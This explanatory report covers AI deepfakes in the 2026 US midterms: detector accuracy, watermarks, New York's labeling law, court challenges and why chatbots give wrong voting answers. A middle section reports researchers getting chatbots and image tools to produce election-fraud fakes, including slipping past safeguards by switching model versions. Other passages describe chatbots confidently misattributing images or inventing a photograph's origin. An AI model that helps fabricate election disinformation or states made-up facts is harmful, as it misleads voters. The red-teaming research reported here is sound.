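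*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured how large the drop in performance can be by testing leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The material was collected from social media and from users of a detection service, and it came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The study compared the results with those on older academic test sets using AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, so a detector that started near 1 would end up close to 0.5.

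Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after the researchers retrained them on the new material, but none matched human forensic analysts. The gain from retraining suggests that much of the problem is outdated training data, which developers can fix with regular updates. The test may also be harsher than everyday use, since people tend to send a detection service the files they already find hard to judge.

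Later tests have mostly produced similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on the 2024 collection. In another test it describes, the accuracy of leading detectors fell toward chance on AI images that had already deceived people online. In a third, lowering the quality of a file defeated most open-source detectors. The paper also cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes, which found the same gap between laboratory and real-world results.

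### What a detector's warning is worth

Even a good detector can mislead a voter when most of the clips it checks are genuine. If 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine clips will flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine clips. These numbers are invented, and the assumed accuracy is rather generous to the detector given the results above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
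|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 116 clips, and only 18 of them, about 16%, are fake. The other 98 are genuine recordings that a voter might now dismiss. There are so many more genuine clips than fakes that a small error rate on the genuine ones produces more false flags than there are fakes.

A clip that the detector does not flag is very probably genuine, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged clips are fake. That is mostly because fakes are rare among the clips checked. If a voter checks only clips that already seem suspicious, and half of those are fake, then 90% of the flagged clips are fake, but so are 10% of the clips that pass. How much a voter can trust a result therefore depends on what share of the clips are fake, which the voter rarely knows.

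The same arithmetic applies to people. Someone as accurate as the average participant in the portrait experiment would catch about 17 of the 20 fakes and wrongly suspect about 140 of the genuine clips, so only about one in nine of the clips they suspected would be fake.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people who wonder whether a picture is real will ask a chatbot rather than look for a specialized detector. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* found that the best image-reading models now beat the young adults in the portrait experiment. But people were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

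Consumer chatbots did much worse with election pictures. In 2026 the Brennan Center showed several of them fake images made with AI for its study. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognizing the fakes. Some credited images they had generated themselves to real photographers or connected them with real events. The difference may be partly because recognizing portraits from two known generators is a narrower task than recognizing invented news scenes. A chatbot also has to choose how to check a picture, and many do not look for the digital marks that would show whether it is fake.

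That August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also received misinformation from several models about fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images. Some models gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published its own articles on the subject.

A chatbot can also correctly identify a fake but give false information about it. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes giving Gemini an AI-made picture of President Donald Trump on a golf course with Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, and a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly reported that the picture had been generated or edited with AI, but added that the original photograph, without the mascot, was taken in March 2024 at a Trump golf club in Florida. Novak could not find any such photograph. A reader who trusted Gemini's answer would have believed that Trump and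 Paxton really met there.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Developers can also mark a file when they create it, so that nobody has to guess its origin later. Provenance data is an attached record of which camera or program made the file and sometimes how people edited it. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, the maker digitally signs the record, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Meta uses C2PA among other signals to decide which posts to label as AI-made, according to EconoTimes.

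A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's version, SynthID, makes changes that are invisible to the eye but that detection software can find, and it is designed to survive cropping and ordinary editing. Google introduced it in 2023, added a checker to Gemini at the end of 2025, and opened a public website for checking images and videos on October 7, 2026, a week before the New York guide came out.

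A valid mark is strong evidence about where a file came from. If the checker finds SynthID in a picture of a ballot-box stuffer, a tool that uses SynthID almost certainly made or altered it. The mark doesn't show how much of the picture is artificial, because someone may only have brightened a real photograph with an AI editor. A signed record from a camera shows that the camera took the picture, but not that the caption is true. The photographs in the Houston ballot rumor could have had valid records from Atlanta and San Francisco, although anyone who read those records would have discovered the lie.

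A missing mark does not show whether a file is fake, because both fakes and genuine files commonly lack one. Most cameras and phones in use do not sign their pictures. A forger can use a generator that adds no mark, or take a screenshot, which does not copy the attached record. Marks are also often lost by accident. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has found that watermarks and provenance data often disappear as content moves between platforms.

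Google's website covers only tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean company. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. The site displayed a message that it had found no SynthID mark and that a partner's tool was unlikely to have made the picture, but that another company's might have. Despite this caveat, Novak worried that many people would see "not detected" and conclude that a picture was real. Checkers can also miss images from their own company's tools, as Meta's sometimes did in a Reuters investigation that Novak cites.

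California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2, 2026, requires AI companies to mark the images their tools generate with provenance data and to offer the public free tools for detecting it. But the law does not require one company's tool to read another company's marks, so a voter may need to try several checkers. When the Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after the law took effect, most chatbots still did not check for the marks (Ahmed 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). Gemini was the exception: it read the provenance data, identified more of the fakes, and recommended consulting other sources as well.

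### The Brennan Center's image test

The Brennan Center's recognition test was part of a study that ran from February to August 2026. The study also examined whether AI companies' safeguards would stop someone from making fake evidence of election fraud. The researchers chose familiar false claims, such as rigged machines and illegal mail ballots, and asked chatbots how to make fake content as convincing as possible. All of them helped. The researchers then asked for 100 ready-made prompts that would work in any image tool. Most chatbots refused because the prompts would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote them after noting that its rules did not list election disinformation among the forbidden uses.

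The researchers ran the prompts through six image generators, all of which produced convincing fakes. The fakes included images of a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the researchers had not requested. Norden gave no success rate, saying only that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. The study is good evidence that all six tools could be misused, but it does not rank them.

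Users could get around several safeguards by switching tools. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo only with a watermark calling it fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. Runway, another generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed wrote that Gemini put the ballots back.

The center ran the image prompts again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported real improvement at only one of the six companies, OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Its faster version drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon, and its slower version refused to make it. Two companies had become more permissive. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than in the spring and no longer added a visible watermark,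 though it still added an invisible one. Meta's tool produced a fake draft executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April. The other three companies changed little, so "more willing than ever" fairly describes only two of the six.

OpenAI's improvement may also be narrow. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in the last week of October, found that OpenAI's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts concerned fraud and election procedures, so both results could be correct if OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for one subject and not the other. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier *Fake Image Factories* tested four generators with 40 prompts and reported a 41% rate of election disinformation,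 but its prompts differed from NewsGuard's, so the two percentages can't show a trend.

Fakes like these also appeared outside the laboratory. In June 2026, people shared a picture of a blue-haired "California voter" stuffing a ballot box. In *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) explained that no such person existed.

Norden said the center contacted all the major AI companies the day it published the August study, and that those it had heard from were willing to talk. The companies' published policies differ. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using its products to mass-produce images or video for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That rule might not cover a single fake photograph of ballot fraud. Google's election statement cites its rules against deception in search, advertising and YouTube. But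 according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, the statement does not discuss safeguards against using Gemini or Google's image and video generators to make deceptive content.

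## New York's labeling law for political deepfakes

Voters and detection tools often miss convincing deepfakes, so many states require anyone who distributes one to label it. New York's rule is subdivision 5 of section 14-106 of the Election Law. Lawmakers passed it in April 2024 as part of the state budget and amended it that June. It requires a label on "materially deceptive media" in political communications but does not ban such media.

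### What counts as materially deceptive media

The law covers images, video, audio, text and any other technological representation of speech or conduct that someone has created or modified, even in part. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Political communication*, sets three conditions, and the material has to meet all of them:

- It looks or sounds so convincing that a reasonable person could not tell it from reality.
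- It shows something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did.
- Someone made it with software, AI or another technological means.

The definition can also cover material made without AI, such as a photograph altered by hand in an editing program. A crude fake does not qualify, because a reasonable person would recognize it as fake. The material can be convincing "visually or audibly", so a cartoon with a cloned voice might qualify because of its sound alone.

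The definition would not cover the photographs in the Houston ballot rumor, because the lie was in the caption. It would probably cover the Senate Republicans' ad about James Talarico if someone ran it in New York, because he never recited his old posts on camera.

The material does not have to show a candidate or harm anyone. A fake picture of a stranger stuffing a ballot box can qualify. A forged government memo can also qualify, because the law covers text. An ordinary text message with the wrong polling place is less clearly covered, because it gives false information but does not depict an event.

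### What counts as a political communication

Section 14-106 does not define "political communication", but subdivision 3 treats bumper stickers, yard signs and buttons as political communications when they promote a candidate, election, ballot measure or issue. The term therefore covers much more than broadcast advertising.

Subdivision 2 requires the words "Paid for by" on communications that a political committee has spent money on. Subdivision 5 does not mention spending, so even an unpaid social media post probably needs a label. A robocall telling people to skip a primary would probably count because it concerns an election, although a defendant could argue that it promotes nobody.

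New York's rule applies all year. Many states regulate AI in political advertising only during a set period near an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

### Who must add the label and what it looks like

The duty applies to any person or organization that distributes or publishes the communication with actual knowledge that the media is materially deceptive. A voter who reposts a video has the same duty as a campaign if they know it is fake, but no duty if they believe it is real.

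The label on visual media must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", with the appropriate word chosen. It must be in the same language as the communication, easy for an average viewer to read, and no smaller than the other text. In audio, a speaker must say it at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes.

The required label uses the word "manipulated" and does not mention AI. That word describes an edited recording better than an invented one, so a viewer who sees it on a fully synthetic video could think that part of the scene happened. The law also does not specify how long the label must stay on screen, so a campaign could show it briefly at the end, after many viewers have scrolled on.

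### The exemptions

Satire and parody are exempt from the labeling requirement, but the subdivision does not define either word.

News organizations may show materially deceptive media if their coverage makes clear that its authenticity is in question. Broadcasters and streaming services may carry a paid political ad without checking it themselves if they have given the buyer labeling requirements consistent with the law.

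Websites, newspapers and magazines are exempt from the labeling requirement for the "initial dissemination" of material that someone else provided. The word "initial" leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a platform that later promotes the same post. But subdivision 6 preserves Section 230, the federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. The duty to label therefore falls mainly on campaigns, political groups and individuals.

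### The amendment of June 2024

The April 2024 version of the law applied to anyone who "knows or should know" that the media was deceptive. Senate Bill 9678 replaced those words with "has actual knowledge", as LegiScan's *NY S09678* (2024) shows. It became law on June 28, 2024, according to AGORA's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)*.

Suppose a county party committee shares a suspicious clip of an opponent without checking it. Under the original wording, the committee would have broken the law if a careful person would have realized the clip was fake, while the amended wording requires proof that the committee knew. Knowledge is much harder to prove, and requiring it gives a campaign some reason not to ask where a useful clip came from. But the original test would have been difficult to apply to good fakes, since careful people often cannot recognize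 them.

The amendment also loosened the requirements for publishers. To be exempt, platforms no longer have to make a good-faith effort to establish that the material is not deceptive. News organizations previously had to include the law's disclosure, but can now express their doubts in the coverage itself.

Under subdivision 7, which the same bill added, the section does not require entities to cancel, edit or label a political communication where doing so would be inconsistent with federal law. The version of the bill on LegiScan limited this protection to "broadcast service providers", while the current law, as published by FindLaw, covers "entities". Lawmakers probably had in mind the federal rule that forbids broadcast stations from censoring candidates' ads. Subdivision 7 does not give any official the power to enforce the labeling rule.

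### Who can enforce the law

A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in unlabeled media can sue if the candidate did not consent to the use and the defendant knew, or should have known, that the media was deceptive. The candidate may ask the state supreme court, a trial court in New York, to stop the distribution and to award court costs and attorneys' fees. The subdivision does not provide for damages.

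That last condition keeps the weaker test that lawmakers removed from the duty to label, and it is unclear how the two fit together. One sensible reading is that a campaign breaks the law by knowingly posting an unlabeled fake, and that a court could also order a supporter to stop sharing it if the supporter should have realized it was fake.

Courts give these cases priority on their calendars. Before an election, the court must grant preliminary relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and a workable remedy exists. To win the case, the candidate must ultimately prove the use of deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

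The State Board of Elections can also act through its Division of Election Law Enforcement. The division's chief enforcement counsel is responsible for enforcing election law across the state, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2025) that American Future Fund, a conservative group, filed to challenge a different disclosure rule. Subdivision 5 sets no fine, so any penalty would have to come from another part of the law.

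Section 14-106 does not mention the attorney general. In the guide, she invites voters to send her office complaints about unlabeled media, but the office would need another law to bring a case. It relied on other law in its case against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, whose robocalls intimidated voters. If a video's only problem is a missing label, the State Board of Elections is the more obvious place to complain.

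Ordinary voters cannot sue under the subdivision, even if a fake deceived them. Neither can an election worker whom a fake shows destroying ballots.

### Bruce Blakeman's videos

The main test of the law in 2026 came from Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive and Republican nominee for governor. Newsday identified at least 17 videos posted between January 1 and July 17 that appeared to contain AI-generated content (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). The videos often featured Governor Kathy Hochul, his Democratic opponent, and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Many had a disclosure at the end, but some had none.

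In May Blakeman posted a cartoon in the style of "South Park" in which Mamdani and Hochul face an angry town hall. Mamdani argues that higher utility bills are good because they change people's behavior, and Hochul adds that the transition may bring temporary hardship. Neither official had said this. City & State's *Hochul said what???* reported that the campaign had used AI to recreate their voices.

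The video had no label at first. When City & State asked about it, the campaign replied that satire needs no disclaimer, and then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post on X. The video itself still had no label, and the tag did not use the words the law requires.

A later ad used Hochul's likeness and voice to attack her on bail reform. ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026) reported that Blakeman called his ads political satire and compared them with late-night comedy. Hochul's campaign called them "straight up lying". One voter who watched the ads for the station thought they would make people believe the candidates held certain ideas.

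On August 10, Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic chair, filed a formal complaint with the State Board. He alleged that Blakeman was breaking the labeling law and paying for the ads with public matching funds, which the state gives to qualifying candidates. A spokesperson for the board declined to comment. Blakeman's campaign said Hochul was trying to distract voters from higher taxes and utility bills.

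Blakeman replied, "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny," according to *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads* (Cruz, 2026). He said he would keep using such ads. Other recent videos showed Hochul robbing a bank and gambling with taxpayers' money.

Three weeks later he posted a mock commercial for a prescription drug. In it, realistic versions of Hochul and Mamdani garden and ride bicycles together while promoting "delusion pills", according to Cole (2026) in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" appear throughout the 43-second video, but that nothing in it mentions AI.

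No ruling on the complaint has come to light, from either the board or a court.

### Whether the videos needed a label

These videos are political communications because a campaign published them to win votes. The campaign made them or had them made, so it knew the scenes were invented. It is harder to decide whether a reasonable person could mistake them for reality, and whether they are satire.

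Viewers would not mistake a "South Park" cartoon for a recording of a town hall, but the voices may have been realistic enough for them to think the campaign had animated real remarks. Election lawyer Sarah Steiner told City & State that the average viewer could reasonably believe this. In her view, a campaign cannot escape the law simply by calling a misleading video parody.

If everybody knew the videos were AI-made, as Blakeman argued, the campaign might not need the satire exemption, because a court could find that the videos were distinguishable from reality and so were not materially deceptive media. However, the law does not make clear whether the test concerns only how convincing a video looks and sounds, or also what viewers can infer from the story and the sponsor's name.

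The satire defense is stronger for some videos than for others. A governor robbing a bank is too absurd for most viewers to take as fact. A politician might say the remarks about utility bills, and the joke depends on exaggerating a position the target may really hold. The drug commercial is in between, because its scenes look realistic but its premise is ridiculous. The Board of Elections would do better to judge each video separately than to accept or reject the defense for all of them.

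Hochul could have sued over the unlabeled videos because she was a candidate. The subdivision gave Mamdani no right to sue because he was not on the ballot in 2026, even though the videos attributed just as many invented words to him.

### Labels on AI ads in other states

About 31 states regulated political deepfakes by October 2026, and at least 28 of them required disclosure, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). Congress had set no national standard.

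Rogelberg reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, close to the Wesleyan Media Project's earlier figure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of this lack of disclosure to the patchwork of state laws.

These percentages do not measure how many advertisers broke the law, because some ads ran in states that require nothing, others were satire, and in some AI had only improved a genuine picture. Measuring compliance would require comparing each ad with the law of the state where it ran, including that law's dates and exemptions. Given these figures, though, a voter cannot treat a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

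Opponents did most of the policing:

- In Texas, State Representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick over ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Texas bans such ads within 30 days of an election, and Goodwin argued that the period should run back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called the video "obvious parody".
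- In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop posting AI videos that attributed invented statements to her. He answered with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".
- In North Carolina, a Democratic challenger sent a similar letter to a Republican state senator, although the state had no law against AI in campaign ads.

OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon's secretary of state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, had broken a two-year-old disclosure law with videos he posted on social media. The primary was already over, so a finding against him could not have helped the voters who saw the videos. A complaint to New York's State Board has the same weakness, which is why a candidate's quick route to court may matter more.

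### Hochul's proposed ban

In January 2026 Hochul proposed going beyond labels. Her plan would bar political ads from showing AI-made versions of candidates in the 90 days before a vote, according to Cole. That period would have included the drug commercial, which Blakeman posted nine weeks before Election Day.

Gothamist described the plan in February as a blanket ban on AI in opposition ads. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, described a narrower plan aimed at malicious deepfakes that impersonate real people with fabricated audio or video to influence elections. One of the governor's examples was a 2025 video from Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign that showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands while his supporters shoplifted and sold drugs. Cole wrote that the video was labeled as AI, so a labeling rule would have allowed it.

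Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the proposal "blatantly unconstitutional" and said that offensive speech has the same protection whether AI or a person produces it. Civil liberties groups argued that laws against impersonation, forgery and fraud already covered much of what Hochul wanted to stop. Benji Federman, who chaired the Broome County Republican Committee, said that AI lets candidates with little money make materials they could not otherwise afford.

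Hochul also used AI to promote herself. Her office had posted an AI-made poster of her in a black leather jacket, and an image from her State of the State address showed her as Rambo. A spokesperson said the ban would not apply to the images because they were not campaign ads. Her use of AI weakened her position politically, though a person can consistently object to fakes of other people while making flattering ones of themselves.

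The legislature was to consider the ban during the budget negotiations that spring. New York still had no law against AI in campaign ads on August 10, when Hughes reported on the complaint against Blakeman.

### The difference between a label and a ban

A labeling law lets people publish any fake as long as they add the required disclaimer, while a ban forbids some fakes altogether. Disclaimer requirements are the most common kind of law, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley.

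Many laws combine labeling requirements and prohibitions. Hawaii banned certain deceptive media during election season unless it carried a disclaimer, as the court's decision on FindLaw explains. In practice, that is close to a labeling requirement. New York's labeling law can also lead to a prohibition, because a court may order a campaign to stop distributing an unlabeled video, although the campaign could presumably republish it with the label.

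| State | Main rule | Does a label make the content legal? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Label realistic fabricated media | Yes, and satire needs no label | In force, no known court ruling |
| California (AB 2839) | Ban on deceptive media likely to harm a candidate or confidence in an election | Only for some speakers and for satire | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii (Act 191) | Ban on harmful deceptive media in election season | Yes | Struck down in January 2026 |
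| Minnesota | Ban on unauthorized deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election | No | Challenged in court |
| Montana (SB 25) | Disclosure on deepfakes in campaign materials | Yes | Blocked for two plaintiffs in September 2026 |

News reports described Montana's law differently. Ambarian's *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (2026) said it required disclosures, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) added that it applied to negative ads. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) described it as a prohibition on using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position.

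### The First Amendment argument against these laws

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted one in July 2024 with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. In September he sued California over two new laws. One of them, AB 2839, let the government or any recipient of prohibited media go to court. His case, Kohls v. Bonta, produced the fullest statement of the argument against such laws:

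1. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech.
2. A law that singles out political speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means that it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
3. Deepfake laws single out political speech for its content.
4. States have less restrictive ways to protect elections.
5. Deepfake laws are therefore unconstitutional.

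States argue that deepfakes resemble fraud and defamation, which the law has long punished. Judge John Mendez rejected the comparison in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). A person who sues for fraud must have relied on the lie and been harmed, while California's AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm. The Supreme Court had already refused to treat all deliberate falsehoods as unprotected in United States v. Alvarez (2012). Mendez wrote in an earlier order that even deliberate lies about the government have constitutional protection, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Political deepfakes and elections*.

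California also argued that it regulated only content posing as an authentic record of events. Mendez answered that the law still singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting equipment, and that it favored one viewpoint by banning fakes that hurt a candidate but allowing those that helped one. By the time of that ruling, both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Hawaii lost on similar grounds on January 30, 2026, when Judge Shanlyn Park found that its law discriminated by content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

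The states have done better at showing a compelling interest. California relied on election integrity and fraud prevention in its brief in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, citing the fake Biden robocall as an example.

California lost because the judge thought it had less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or allowed only injured candidates to sue. It could also have relied on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, or on people answering false speech with true speech. For that last option, the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to the chatbot Grok.

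The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for officials to counter. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that opposing experts in the Hawaii case also disagreed about counter-speech. The states have a good point about the last days of a campaign, when a correction may not reach voters in time. The Brennan Center's later tests also weaken the case for relying on chatbots, most of which were bad at recognizing fake election images. But a state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that California had not done so.

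He mentioned as one alternative that California could fund its own educational campaigns about AI. The New York guide is a small example of that approach and does not restrict anyone's speech.

### Whether a label is less of a burden

California argued that AB 2839 did not censor satirists because they could publish their work with a disclaimer. Judge Mendez held that the disclaimer requirement forced them to speak and would "kill the joke", according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The institute, which represents Kohls, said the required label was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether the Harris video violated it.

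States can answer that political ads have long carried compulsory statements. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers that identify an ad's sponsor, using a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. That precedent helps labeling laws only partly, because a label such as "This video has been manipulated" goes beyond identifying the speaker and warns viewers about the message. Courts may be more suspicious of a warning, especially one that an opponent can use as an accusation.

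New York successfully defended another disclosure rule in October 2025. American Future Fund wanted to run ads attacking socialism before New York City's mayoral election without revealing its donors. Judge Jennifer Rearden refused its request because the group had not shown that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ads Can Decry Socialism, But Not Socialists* (2025). The suit concerned section 14-107 and did not challenge the deepfake label, so it is only modest evidence that a New York judge would uphold the labeling rule.

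### The Montana ruling and the California appeal

In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates for its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's commissioner of political practices began investigating. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, then sued.

Judge Susan Watters granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The commissioner had said he would dismiss the candidates' complaints, but she ruled that this did not end the case.

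Her order protects only the committee and Bartel, so Montana could still enforce the law against anyone else. It is also preliminary, and she could rule differently after a full hearing. But the case suggests that other states' labeling laws could also be blocked, because the judge protected the altered flyers even though they were crude attacks on particular candidates.

California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the institute's record of the case showed no decision by August. The March brief's arguments, as described in that record, all concern AB 2655, the companion law requiring large platforms to deal with deceptive content. Mendez struck down that law under federal rules for online platforms without deciding the free speech question, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The appeal may therefore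 resolve little about labels.

### How New York's law might fare

New York's law avoids several faults that Mendez found in California's. It treats flattering and damaging fakes alike, and it exempts satire without requiring a label. Only a depicted candidate can sue, and a distributor has no duty to label without actual knowledge. These limits make the law easier to defend than those of California and Hawaii, and court rulings in those states do not bind New York judges.

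The law still has weak points. It applies all year, even to deepfakes that pose no risk of harm. The label must be at least as large as the other text, so a video with a large headline needs an equally large warning. A judge who applied strict scrutiny could also ask why New York did not try a narrower rule first.

The satire exemption is probably the law's best protection against a court challenge, because without it New York would face much the same objection that defeated California. It is probably also the law's biggest practical problem, since a campaign can call almost any attack satire and leave the Board of Elections to decide whether it is, perhaps after people have voted.

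A narrower law covering only false voting information would raise fewer constitutional problems. But it would not have required a label on the Blakeman videos that drew complaints, because those attacked his opponents' records and contained no voting information.

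## Why chatbots give wrong answers about voting

New York's labeling law is unlikely to help a voter who gets a wrong date from a chatbot, because the answer does not depict an event and the company behind the chatbot has no actual knowledge that it is false. Such errors can come from the language model or from the web pages the chatbot retrieves. Either could happen when a New Yorker asks, in the fall of 2026, where and when to vote.

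### What a correct answer contains

The New York State Board of Elections' *2026 Political Calendar* gives the dates and deadlines. Election Day was November 3, and early voting ran from October 24 to November 1. A new registration had to reach the board by October 24. A voter who had moved needed to get a change of address to the board by October 19 to be sure that staff would process it. Voters could request a mail ballot by post or online until October 24, or in person until November 2. The completed ballot had to be postmarked by November 3 and arrive by November 10.

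A voter's polling place depends on the address where they are registered, so no calendar can give it. A chatbot usually doesn't have that address. Dominicanos USA, a civic group, advises New York City voters to confirm both their early voting site and their Election Day site, which are often different, as NYPIRG pointed out.

The correct election year can also depend on the office. A 2023 law moved many county, town and village elections to even-numbered years, and the state's highest court upheld it in October 2025, according to City & State (2025). So local officials who won two-year terms in November 2025 had to run again in 2026 rather than 2027. WAER's *New York's even-year election law consolidates ballots and raises stakes* (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which federal, state and local races shared one ballot. But Long Island Press (2026) reported that the law does not apply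 to New York City, or to sheriffs, county clerks and district attorneys anywhere in the state.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

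This process doesn't look up facts in a table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written "The deadline to register in New York is October" and gives "24" a 70% probability and "9" a 20% probability. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so about one voter in five would read October 9.

The same chatbot can therefore give two voters different answers. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) observed this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, they asked six models about voting in ten states, not including New York. Some models gave correct information in one answer and got the same point wrong in another.

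### Why a model may guess

A model learns the form of an answer more easily than its content. Thousands of web pages mention a registration deadline, so the model learns well that a sentence about one includes a date. The address of an early voting site in a rural county may appear on only a handful of pages. If a voter asks for it, the model can still name a plausible school or firehouse, which may be the wrong place.

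Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it does not know, but common ways of scoring models reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Developers who choose among models using scores without this penalty will tend to end up with models that guess.

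A voter would want wrong answers penalized even more heavily, because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, whereas after an "I don't know" they can look up the date on the State Board's website in a few minutes.

A model that rarely guesses when it lacks an answer can still give more wrong answers than one that always guesses. Suppose one model can answer 98 of 100 voting questions and makes up answers to the other two. It would give two wrong answers. A second model that can answer only 60 of the questions and makes up answers to one in ten of the other 40 would give four wrong answers and leave 36 questions unanswered.

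Guessing matters most when a voter asks about something obscure and a web search finds nothing. The model then has to either respond that it has no answer or make one up.

### How web search helps and where it fails

With web search, a chatbot can use a page published that morning instead of relying on text from before its training ended. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an issue of a newsletter on technology and elections, explains the method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. It usually has four steps:

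1. The chatbot determines whether the question needs a search.
2. It writes a query and sends it to a search engine.
3. The software selects passages from the results and adds them to the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, often with links.

Errors can enter at every step. Sometimes the chatbot does not search. In the ISD study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched when it gave no citations. For New York voters, an answer based only on training data is especially risky on local races, because text written before October 2025 would have described the even-year law as still in dispute.

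A query can also be too broad. If it leaves out the county, the results will mostly concern the state or the country. *The 2026 midterms* (Finn, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that generative AI tends to skew its answers about politics toward the national level.

Chatbots may also be unable to get the best information. Several major news organizations block AI companies from collecting their pages, so chatbots draw more on other sources. New York's polling place lookup is public, but it requires filling in a form, which an ordinary web search does not do. A chatbot may therefore find the lookup page but not the voter's poll site.

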